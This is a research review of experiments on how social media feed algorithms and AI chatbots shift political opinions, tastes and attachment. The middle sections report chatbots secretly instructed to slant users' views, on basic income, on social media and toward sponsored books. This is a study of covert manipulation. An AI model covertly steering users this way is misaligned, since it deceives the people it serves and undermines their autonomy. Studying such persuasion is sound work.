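The data on followed accounts support this explanation. Of the participants, 2,387 let the researchers see which accounts they followed. People who had switched the algorithm on followed more conservative accounts than those who had stayed on the chronological feed (0.17 SD), and in particular more conservative political activists (0.18 SD). They did not follow significantly more liberal accounts. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

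Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, so the researchers could check what people who had switched the algorithm on would see if they returned to the chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (about 60%) higher in these people's chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. The two groups had not differed in this way before the trial. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 2.6 to 15.5 points, because only 599 people ran the extension at the end and most of them had started on the algorithmic feed.

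The recommender in the Chinese sleep campaign had probably learned from users' responses, and this kept their feeds different after the campaign ended. On X, the accounts users followed could also keep their feeds different. Either way, a short period of exposure changes what a person sees later, whether or not it has changed what they like.

New follows probably can't account for the whole shift in opinion. If they were the only cause, and people's opinions moved in proportion to the number of conservative accounts they followed, then following 1 SD more of these accounts would have to move opinions by 0.12/0.17, or about 0.7 SD. That would be a very large effect for a few weeks of reading posts. Posts that the algorithm added from accounts people did not follow presumably contributed as well.

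Nobody in the trial switched the algorithm on and then off again, and the final survey took place while participants were still supposed to be using their assigned feeds. Long-standing users of the algorithm did not change their opinions when they left it, and Gauthier and colleagues infer from this that the opinions persist. To test this directly, researchers would have to move the people who started using the algorithm during the trial back to the chronological feed and survey them again a few months later.

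### Other explanations for the difference

Sample size doesn't explain why switching off had no effect. That half of the trial had more than three times as many people as the switching-on half, so its estimate was more precise. If switching off had fully reversed the effect of switching on, the estimate would have been −0.12 SD, but the actual estimate was 0.14 SD away from that. Combining the uncertainty of both estimates gives this gap a standard error of about 0.05 SD, so chance alone would rarely produce it.

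The small sample is more of a problem for estimating the size of the effect. With 1,206 people, an estimate had to reach about 0.08 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, an estimate could be significant only if it were too high by at least two thirds. The lower end of the interval, 0.04 SD, may therefore be closer to the true effect than the headline figure. The result for followed accounts is even less certain, because only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed shared their account names.

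People who choose a chronological feed might also react differently to an algorithm. In this sample they were slightly older, more often white and more likely to have a college degree, and they used X more often, particularly for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics and got similar results. The groups could still differ in ways that the researchers could not measure. For example, someone who turns off an algorithm may care more about controlling what she sees, and so pay more attention when a new kind of post appears.

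Dropout and imperfect compliance seem less important. People who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to leave the study (22.7%, compared with 20.9% of the others), but the researchers calculated how far selective dropout could have distorted the results and found that it did not explain them. About 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and data from the extension showed a similar rate, 89%, among those who ran it.

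Different survey questions may explain part of the contrast with Meta's trials. Party loyalty is hard to shift in a few weeks, whereas many people had no settled opinion about a criminal investigation that was still in the news. The results agree on affective polarization, which researchers measured on both companies' platforms. But different questions can't explain the contrast within the X trial, because people who switched the algorithm off answered the same questions.

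Gauthier and colleagues also point to experiments in which people left Facebook. Deactivating accounts in 2018 reduced political polarization. In 2020 it reduced self-reported votes for Trump relative to his opponent, though this effect did not meet the preregistered threshold for significance. These results fit the idea that the accounts people follow affect their political attitudes, since leaving Facebook cuts people off from those accounts, while switching to a chronological feed does not. People who leave also spend that time on something else, so the comparison is only suggestive.

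### How little the political mix changed

X's algorithm made the feed only slightly more conservative. Conservative posts rose from about 15 in every 100 in the chronological feed to 17 in the algorithmic one, and liberal posts rose from 32 to 33. Other changes were much larger. Posts from news organisations fell from 27 in every 100 to 11, while those from political activists rose from about 22 to 27 and those from entertainment accounts rose from 42 to 52. The average post in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes as one in the chronological feed.

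Opinions seem to have changed most among the people whose feeds shifted least towards conservative content. Among Democrats, conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political content they saw, a large proportional increase, but their opinions hardly moved. Among Republicans and independents, the share rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%, yet they accounted for most of the shift in opinion. The trial was too small to test differences between these groups reliably. Still, the pattern is hard to explain by repetition of conservative content alone. It makes more sense if people more readily accept messages that suit their existing views, or if losing news coverage or seeing more activists matters more than the number of conservative posts.

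The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain that the algorithm promotes whatever political content gets the most engagement, and that content happened to be more conservative during this period. Elsewhere, the algorithm might push people in a different political direction.

### Trials that changed the tone of feeds

An algorithmic feed differs from a chronological one in many ways at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran a more targeted experiment, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, that changed the amount of hostile political content in X's algorithmic feed. They used a browser extension, so they did not need the company's cooperation. Whenever a participant opened the feed, a language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other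 party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of participants' feeds before the changes began.

The trial ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and participants saw their normal feeds for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds, which reduced exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. The researchers surveyed everyone the day after the trial ended.

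People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100 (interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (interval 0.2 to 4.8). Both effects were only just significant, and they were similar for Democrats and Republicans. Three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

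Participants saw about 158 posts a day, roughly 17 of them hostile. One treatment removed about 15 hostile posts a day and the other added only about 4, but their estimated effects were similar in size. The intervals around these estimates are wide, so the true effects may differ considerably. An added post might also matter more than a removed one, because the added posts came from other participants' feeds and many were probably from accounts the user had never seen.

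Piccardi and colleagues also placed short surveys inside the feed. Hostile posts made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, by about 4 to 5 points out of 100. By the final survey, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on emotions, but the change in feelings towards the other party remained.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a similar browser extension in a much longer trial, altering the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might reduce hostility, chose three entries and added two of their own. Each participant got one of these five algorithms or, in the control group, the platform's usual ranking.

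Two of the algorithms reordered posts to favour qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of them also ranked insults and outrage lower. A third replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. A fourth showed posts that contradict stereotypes, such as a liberal group taking a typically conservative position. The last added news from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings, so that news made up as much as 15% of the feed.

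On average, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The index combined people's warmth towards each party with how comfortable they were being friends with supporters of the other side. The gap in warmth shrank by 1.5 degrees on the 100-point scale, because people felt both warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Only two algorithms had significant effects individually: the one that both promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage (0.042 SD) and the one that added news (0.044 SD).

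Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm left affective polarization unchanged, but they could easily have missed an effect of this size because the interval around their estimate runs from about −0.04 to 0.03 SD.

Stray and colleagues found no larger effect after six months than Piccardi and colleagues found after a week. The trials used different algorithms and slightly different measures, so this is weak evidence that the effect stops growing. Stray and colleagues think six months was long enough for people to adjust fully to the new ranking. They could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so reranking everything participants saw might have had a larger effect. However, only 3,739 people answered the final survey, and they found no significant change in two closely related outcomes, empathy for the other party and support for political violence.

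### Engagement ranking on Bluesky and YouTube

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes an eight-week experiment around the 2024 election on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders design feeds. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to a feed they built to rank posts by predicted engagement (as most platforms do), a chronological feed, or a new feed that reduced toxic posts and posts from extreme users.

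The engagement-based feed contained 13% to 17% more toxic content than the chronological one. It also had 5% more moralised and emotional posts about political groups before the election and 23% more after it. People who used it became less accurate at judging what other users considered acceptable, and after the election they perceived more dislike between the parties. But there was no detectable change in how extreme their own positions on issues were. Northwestern University (2026) emphasises that the new feed reduced the amplification of divisive content without making the platform less enjoyable.

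The trial was too small to rule out modest effects on attitudes. With about 670 people per feed, effects smaller than about 0.11 SD are indistinguishable from zero in a single survey, though the weekly surveys add some precision. According to Nature's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer warned about this before the trial began, because similar studies with far larger samples had found much smaller effects. The results are therefore stronger evidence that engagement ranking can change beliefs about other people than that it doesn't change people's own opinions.

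Evidence from YouTube also suggests small short-term effects. Stray and colleagues cite experiments by Liu and others, published in PNAS in 2025, in which brief exposure to one-sided video recommendations had limited effects on polarization. They caution that results from these and other laboratory studies on simulated platforms may not apply to real ones. Such experiments also can't test the mechanism that Gauthier and colleagues propose, because people who see slanted videos in a single session can't subscribe to new channels and keep watching them for weeks.

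| Change to the feed | Platform | People in the trial | Duration | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Facebook and Instagram | about 44,000 | 3 months | None detected |
| No reshared posts | Facebook | about 23,000 | 3 months | None detected |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected, 0.12 SD or more ruled out |
| Algorithm switched on | X | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Opinions on policy and news 0.12 SD more conservative |
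| Algorithm switched off | X | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Fewer hostile posts | X | 727 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards other party |
| More hostile posts | X | 529 | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder towards other party |
| Five less divisive rankings | Facebook, X and Reddit | 9,386 | up to 6 months | Affective polarization down 0.027 SD |
| Engagement-based or less toxic feed | Bluesky | 2,000 | 8 weeks | No change detected in extremity on issues |

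### Seeing more of what one dislikes

Models of preference amplification assume that a feed shows people more of what they already like, and that they then come to like it more. The first assumption often fails on X. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the two feeds of 715 American users. They scored the posts in each feed on a standard psychological list of 19 values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared the scores with each user's own values. The algorithmic feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them.

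Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with, and X's ranking uses engagement as a sign of interest. The researchers write in Fast Company Middle East that, compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm mostly promoted posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature.

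Accounts of the study differ on how the researchers learned what users valued. Stanford HAI describes a survey, while the article in Fast Company Middle East refers to the values users had expressed in their own posts. A survey would better measure what people want from a feed, because they may post more about what angers them than about what they care for.

Someone who sees more and more posts about a subject may therefore like it no more than before, and may never have liked it at all. In the trial on X, Democrats who switched the algorithm on saw conservative posts take up a larger share of their political content, but their opinions were about the same after seven weeks. This fits the laboratory experiments in which repeating negative words did not make people like them.

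### Separating repetition from content

None of these researchers showed two groups the same messages at different frequencies. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources, people also saw less incivility and less content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. Switching on X's algorithm changed whose posts people saw, how popular those posts were and how much news people saw, and it increased engagement with the platform. Any of these changes could have affected opinions. Stray and colleagues' news algorithm also changed more than one thing, because adding news to a feed gives people new information and reduces the share taken up by everything else.

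Piccardi and colleagues' experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of new accusations. Four extra hostile posts a day would add up to 28 over the week. Each might accuse the other party of something new, so a reader could end up with 28 new reasons to dislike it, which would be ordinary persuasion. The researchers would see the same colder feelings if she had read one accusation 28 times and gradually come to believe it, which would be closer to the illusory truth effect.

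People who saw more posts attacking the other party liked that party less, even though they also saw its name and its politicians more often. If mere exposure were the dominant influence, they should have liked the party slightly more. Repetition may still have softened their reaction a little, but what the posts said about the party evidently mattered more than how often it appeared.

A trial could separate these influences by giving three groups of users the same number of political posts, from equally popular accounts and with the same tone. One group would see a single accusation against a politician in many wordings, another would see many different accusations against the same politician, and the third would see posts about other politicians. Comparing the first two groups would show whether repeating one claim changes attitudes as much as making new ones. Comparing either with the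 third would show the combined effect of the attacks and the politician's greater visibility. Isolating the effect of visibility would require a fourth group that saw the same politician equally often in neutral posts.

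## Repeated slant from chatbots compared with open persuasion

A chatbot can bring the same idea into conversations about budgeting, job applications or the news, and word it differently each time. It can also argue for the idea at length and answer objections, and people who use it every day may come to trust it. Repetition, argument and trust could each change what someone wants, but an experiment that combines them can't show which one mattered.

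### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closest to testing repetition in ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of popular products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions.

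For 1,422 participants, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. It was to raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without the instruction. A further 632 did the same, then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end of the eight weeks. The researchers paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week. They chose UBI because many Americans have no settled opinion on it and it fits easily into conversations about money and work.

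| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question index | 0.034 SD (interval 0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is statistically significant only on the preregistered one-sided test. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no effect and no sign of one building up. Velez and colleagues cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

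The chatbot had far fewer chances to mention UBI than the researchers expected. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen a mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had seen a mention, but the chatbot had raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

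Some of those mentions didn't argue the side the researchers had assigned. Before the final survey opened, 44% of the covert group had at least one conversation that did, and the average was 1.2 such conversations per person, so few people can have received the intended argument often. The trial shows that it is hard to get a chatbot to repeat a political message covertly, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of frequent repetition.

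### Why the covert effect was so small

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that people have to receive a message before they can accept it. The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes people who never received the argument. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on the people it reached, if the instruction affected nobody else. If they had moved by 0.36 SD, as people did after the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD. Low reach therefore explains about a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and a weaker effect on the people reached explains the remaining factor of five.

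Velez and colleagues also checked whether people who heard more arguments moved further. They used everyone's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. In the covert group, the third with the most predicted openings later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but the effect was no larger in the top third. If every conversation counted equally, each would move people by about 0.034 / 1.2 = 0.028 SD, so the top third should have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third. The test was too imprecise to tell a difference that small from none.

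Both of the chatbot's models could persuade people. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, a single conversation about UBI shifted opinions by 0.56 SD with one model and by 0.82 SD with the other. But the covert instruction limited how much the models could say about UBI. The sentences that named it came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Secrecy alone doesn't explain the result either, as a pilot on the same platform shows. Before the main trial, Velez and colleagues gave some users a chatbot secretly instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health, and others a chatbot instructed to be balanced. They then paid people to discuss social media, to make sure the subject came up. Attitudes moved by 0.17 SD, five times as much as in the covert UBI trial.

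The pilot mostly changed beliefs. Agreement that heavy social media use harms young people's mental health, and that scientists consider social media harmful, each fell by nearly 0.2 SD. Support for banning under-16s from social media fell by only 0.045 SD, which was indistinguishable from zero. An argument that changes what people believe about social media may have little effect on which policies they support.

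Users may also pay little attention to a remark about UBI when they have asked about something else. But some did notice. The covert group was 0.13 SD more likely than the control group to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it, although they did not use it less during the trial. A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and more users would probably notice.

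Part of the gap comes from timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, but someone in the covert group might have last heard about UBI weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations included an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about twice the overall figure. These people were not a random subset, so the comparison is only suggestive.

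The control group used an unmodified chatbot, so the trial does not measure the effect of any slant that models have by default. That effect could matter, because *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with a language model shifted people's opinions even when the researchers had not told it to persuade.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects found in studies have not carried over to the real world. The difficulty of reaching people would help explain this. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, only about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude were about elections or voting in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms. But successful covert persuasion would be hard to see from outside, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that it isn't happening.

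### What open persuasion achieves and how long it lasts

When people discuss an issue, chatbots persuade them better than skilled humans do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people discussed British policy issues, typically for 14 minutes, without knowing whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI models shifted people's views by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters and 6.9 for professional canvassers.

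The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The models averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached. Across all the groups of humans and models in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims was a poorer predictor.

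Open persuasion by a chatbot is argument rather than repetition, since people hear dozens of different claims in one sitting. A covert remark about universal basic income can contain only one or two claims.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by some of the same researchers, found that talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the figure was 52%. The written message alone therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

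Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behaviour. People who had talked to a model gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did, and people who had talked to canvassers gave 7 pence more. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect.

Opinions also drifted back, though not completely.

| Subject of the conversation | Time until follow-up | Share of the initial effect left |
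|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | all of it |
| Social media (pilot) | 3 weeks | 58% |
| British politics, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Social media (pilot) | 9 weeks | 16%, indistinguishable from zero |
| British policies, several models | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The first row comes from *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), which followed 400 people and measured a general outlook instead of an opinion on an issue. Two weeks may be too short for the effect to fade much. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports an effect after two weeks, but it studied only about 50 people.

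The last row, from Hackenburg and colleagues, has by far the longest follow-up. By then, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An effect that lost 60% of what remained each month would be down to 1% of its original size after five months. A small part of the change therefore seems to last much longer than the rest, although the table combines different subjects and models.

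Fading could also narrow the tenfold gap in the UBI trial. If the open conversation's effect faded as GPT-4o's did, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD after a month. It would then be roughly twice the covert effect on the people the covert slant reached, down from five times.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that nobody has established whether repeated conversations would sustain such effects or make them grow. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected relevant data from 770 Italians, who each had four weekly conversations with one model about one topic, such as climate change. But the study had no group without conversations, and it measured opinion change by asking people how far each conversation had altered their views.

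The clearest case of heavy repetition involves a much simpler judgement. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided 300 times whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and each time saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and the researchers report that people's judgements became more biased. The repeated slant affected what people thought they saw, not what they preferred.

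### Slanted recommendations and writing suggestions

A chatbot can start persuading as soon as a user asks for advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers used either a search engine or a chatbot to pick an e-book to keep. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

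| How people saw sponsored books | Share choosing one |
|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with warning and labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid its intent | 40.7% |

Arguing for the books made far more difference than putting them first. When the chatbot hid its intent, it lost more than half of that gain, but it was still considerably more effective than placement alone, and few people noticed. Covert slant can evidently work when someone wants a recommendation and has no strong preference among unfamiliar options.

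Salvi and colleagues then tested how much people valued their choice by offering them a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. The researchers take this as a sign of genuine conviction. It does suggest that people steered by the chatbot wanted their books about as much as the others wanted theirs, but the steered people were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. Once people learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points. These results give little evidence that the chatbot changed people's taste in books, even though it changed which book they took.

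Each person also made only one choice. Repeated exposure to the same slant may be hard to achieve in everyday chatbot use too. According to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), people asked for product recommendations in about 2% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025, and chatbots often name different products when someone repeats the same request. Paid placement could make the answers more uniform.

Writing assistants can suggest the same side of an issue many times within a single task. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write about public issues, some using an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports. People who used the biased tool moved towards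 its position by about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift, and that the suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments. The researchers attribute this to people writing the biased view themselves. That would fit the large replication by Vaidis and colleagues, in which people who wrote an essay against their own view moved towards the position they had argued. But attitudes also shifted among people who didn't accept the suggestions, so writing can't be the whole explanation.

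Assistants may also influence people through the ideas they offer. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant largely determined which ones they considered. If it mostly offers arguments against the death penalty, a writer will consider more of them than she would have thought of alone. This resembles relative exposure, applied to reasons instead of pictures or names. Williams-Ceci and colleagues surveyed people right after the task, so the results don't show whether the new attitudes lasted.

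### Companionship and trust

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment with the longest daily exposure to a chatbot of any discussed here, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

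At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference was only 4 points, because people had come to like the warm versions less and the cold ones more. Yet by the end of the month, those who had talked to warm versions were 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future (interval 3.2 to 8.5). Moderately warm versions had the strongest effect. People can evidently want more of something while enjoying it less, so researchers who measured only liking would miss this effect.

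A separate group had only one conversation and showed no reliable effect on this interest a month later. Repetition may be necessary, or the effect of a single conversation may have faded, since this group had gone weeks without one while the daily users answered at the end of their month of conversations. The daily users also had twenty new conversations rather than one repeated message, so they may have learned what AI companionship is like and decided they wanted it.

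Kirk and colleagues did not test whether attachment made people easier to persuade. In the UBI trial, average trust in the chatbot rose slightly over the first four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Once the covert persuasion began, the views of people who already trusted the chatbot shifted by 0.060 SD, compared with 0.021 SD for the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Kirk and colleagues found that letting a chatbot remember earlier conversations, which might build trust, made little difference to most of their results. *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day experiment with 992 people, found that personalised models changed how people sought advice and shared information, but neither change means that people adopted the model's views.

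People may be receptive to a chatbot before they have had time to trust it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated matters such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine.

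Researchers could test whether trust adds anything to this by randomly assigning people to use a warm or a cold chatbot for several months. The chatbots would not try to persuade them during that time, and then both would make the same argument in the same words.

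## How small effects persist, add up and spread

The longest of the political trials lasted only about six months, while many people use the same platforms for years. Critics of feeds argue that an effect too small to notice over a few weeks could become large over years. Whether it does depends mostly on how much of each week's shift persists into the next.

Suppose that a feed shifts someone's views by s every week, and that a share ρ of the earlier shift survives each week. After n weeks, the total is

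total = s × (1 − ρⁿ) / (1 − ρ)

As with the build-up of television advertising, fading eventually cancels out each new push, and the total settles at s/(1 − ρ). With a push of 0.02 SD a week, the totals in SD are:

| Share surviving each week (ρ) | After 7 weeks | After 26 weeks | After a year | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
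| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 2.0 |

These cases can't be distinguished with a seven-week trial. In the trial on X, the estimated effect of switching the algorithm on was 0.12 SD, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21, and all three seven-week figures fall within that interval. Yet the eventual totals range from 0.1 SD, which few people would notice, to 2 SD, which would move the average person past about 98% of people who had not used the feed.

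Researchers could learn more by ending the exposure and surveying people again, which few of the trials did. Eight weeks after the exposure ends, 43% of the shift would remain if ρ is 0.9 and 92% if it is 0.99.

### When small effects add up

The psychologist Robert Abelson made the classic case that small effects add up in 1985, using the example of baseball. A batter's skill predicts very little about any single turn at bat but a great deal about a whole season. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* argues that his assumptions are unlikely to hold in psychological research, and that a long-term effect can be smaller than the effect on one occasion.

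Baseball suits the argument because luck at one turn has little to do with luck at the next, so it averages out. Much of the variation in what people watch does not average out, since someone who watches a lot of cooking this week will probably do so next week too. If an effect of size d recurs over n weeks, and people's scores in any two weeks correlate at r, the effect on their totals is

d × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

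Over 100 weeks, a weekly effect of 0.02 SD on viewing grows to 0.2 SD if each person's viewing is uncorrelated from week to week, but only to 0.028 SD if the correlation between any two weeks is 0.5. In the second case, the extra minutes still add up, but their total stays small compared with the differences between people.

Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, worry that psychologists now too readily assume that small effects accumulate. They looked at the 48 articles that had cited one influential defence of small effects. Thirty-one used it to argue that some effect mattered, and none considered any argument against. They also list several reasons why a repeated effect might not grow. People get used to things, they resist attempts to influence them, and some feelings return to a set point, as happiness often does after a change in circumstances.

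### How fast the shifts fade

The chatbot experiments give a rough estimate of ρ for persuasion. About 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, which implies a ρ of about 0.8. In the experiments on British policies, 14% of the effect remained after five to ten months, which implies a ρ between 0.91 and 0.96. These figures come from different studies, but they would be consistent if most of a shift fades within weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

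That small part could eventually make up most of the effect. Suppose that 85% of each week's push of 0.02 SD fades with a ρ of 0.8 and the other 15% with a ρ of 0.99. After seven weeks the total is 0.09 SD, and only 0.02 SD of it is durable. The total eventually reaches 0.39 SD, and 0.30 SD of it is durable. A short trial would therefore measure mainly the part that fades quickly.

This calculation assumes that the weekly effect stays the same size for years, but most of the evidence on repetition suggests otherwise. In many experiments, the first few exposures increased liking the most, and in some, liking eventually fell. Among the Romanian students who read articles against dietary supplements, almost all of the change in opinion happened in the first week.

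The trials that made feeds less hostile also suggest that effects level off. Moving hostile posts down X's feed for a week made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party. If the same effect were added every week, with a ρ of 0.9, the gain after four months would be about 17 degrees. Stray and colleagues changed feeds for longer than that, and the gap in warmth between the parties shrank by 1.5 degrees. Their algorithms were different and perhaps weaker, but even a weekly effect a quarter as large should have added up to about 4 degrees. Stray and colleagues also cite industry experience that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months.

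Some adjustments take much longer. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of almost 35 million people on the music service Pandora, which kept each listener at the same level of advertising for 21 months. Listeners in the highest group heard more than twice as many advertisements as those in the lowest. People who heard more advertisements listened less, and the long-run response was three times as large as a one-month trial would have shown. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora trial with more than seven million users, in which the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise.

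A threefold increase fits a ρ of about 0.91. If ρ had been 0.99, the response would have grown about fourteenfold. The Pandora trials therefore show that small effects can build up for a year and then stop growing. The trials measured how much people used a service, which depends on habit and on slowly noticing the advertisements, so taste in music may behave differently.

An effect can also last because the feed keeps renewing it, even if little of it would persist on its own. On X, people who had followed activists through the algorithm kept seeing those activists' posts after it was switched off. In the model, this means the weekly push did not fall to zero, so their opinions could persist even if ρ was low.

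### Evidence from decades of television

Nobody has run a ten-year randomised trial of a feed. The closest evidence comes from television, where mountains or cable channel numbering gave some places more exposure than others for reasons unrelated to what people there wanted.

During the Cold War, most East Germans could watch West German television, but about a tenth lived too far from the transmitters or behind hills. In *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, Bursztyn and Cantoni compared what the two groups bought after reunification in 1990, when Western goods reached the shops. More than three decades of access had no detectable effect on total spending. But people with access spent more on the kinds of goods that West German television had advertised most, by 1.5% for each extra daily minute of advertising in the 1980s.

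By 1998 the difference had vanished, even though some people in the East had started watching the advertisements thirty years before the others. The shift may have faded, as it would with a low ρ. Or the people who had missed the advertisements may have caught up, since everyone in the East could watch the same channels from 1990.

Early exposure had a longer effect in Italy. Silvio Berlusconi's television network, Mediaset, reached about half the population in 1985 and nearly everyone by 1990. It showed mostly light entertainment and films, and had no news programmes until 1991. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2018) found that places with early access gave Berlusconi's party about 1 percentage point more of the vote when he first stood for election in 1994. The difference lasted for five elections, until 2008.

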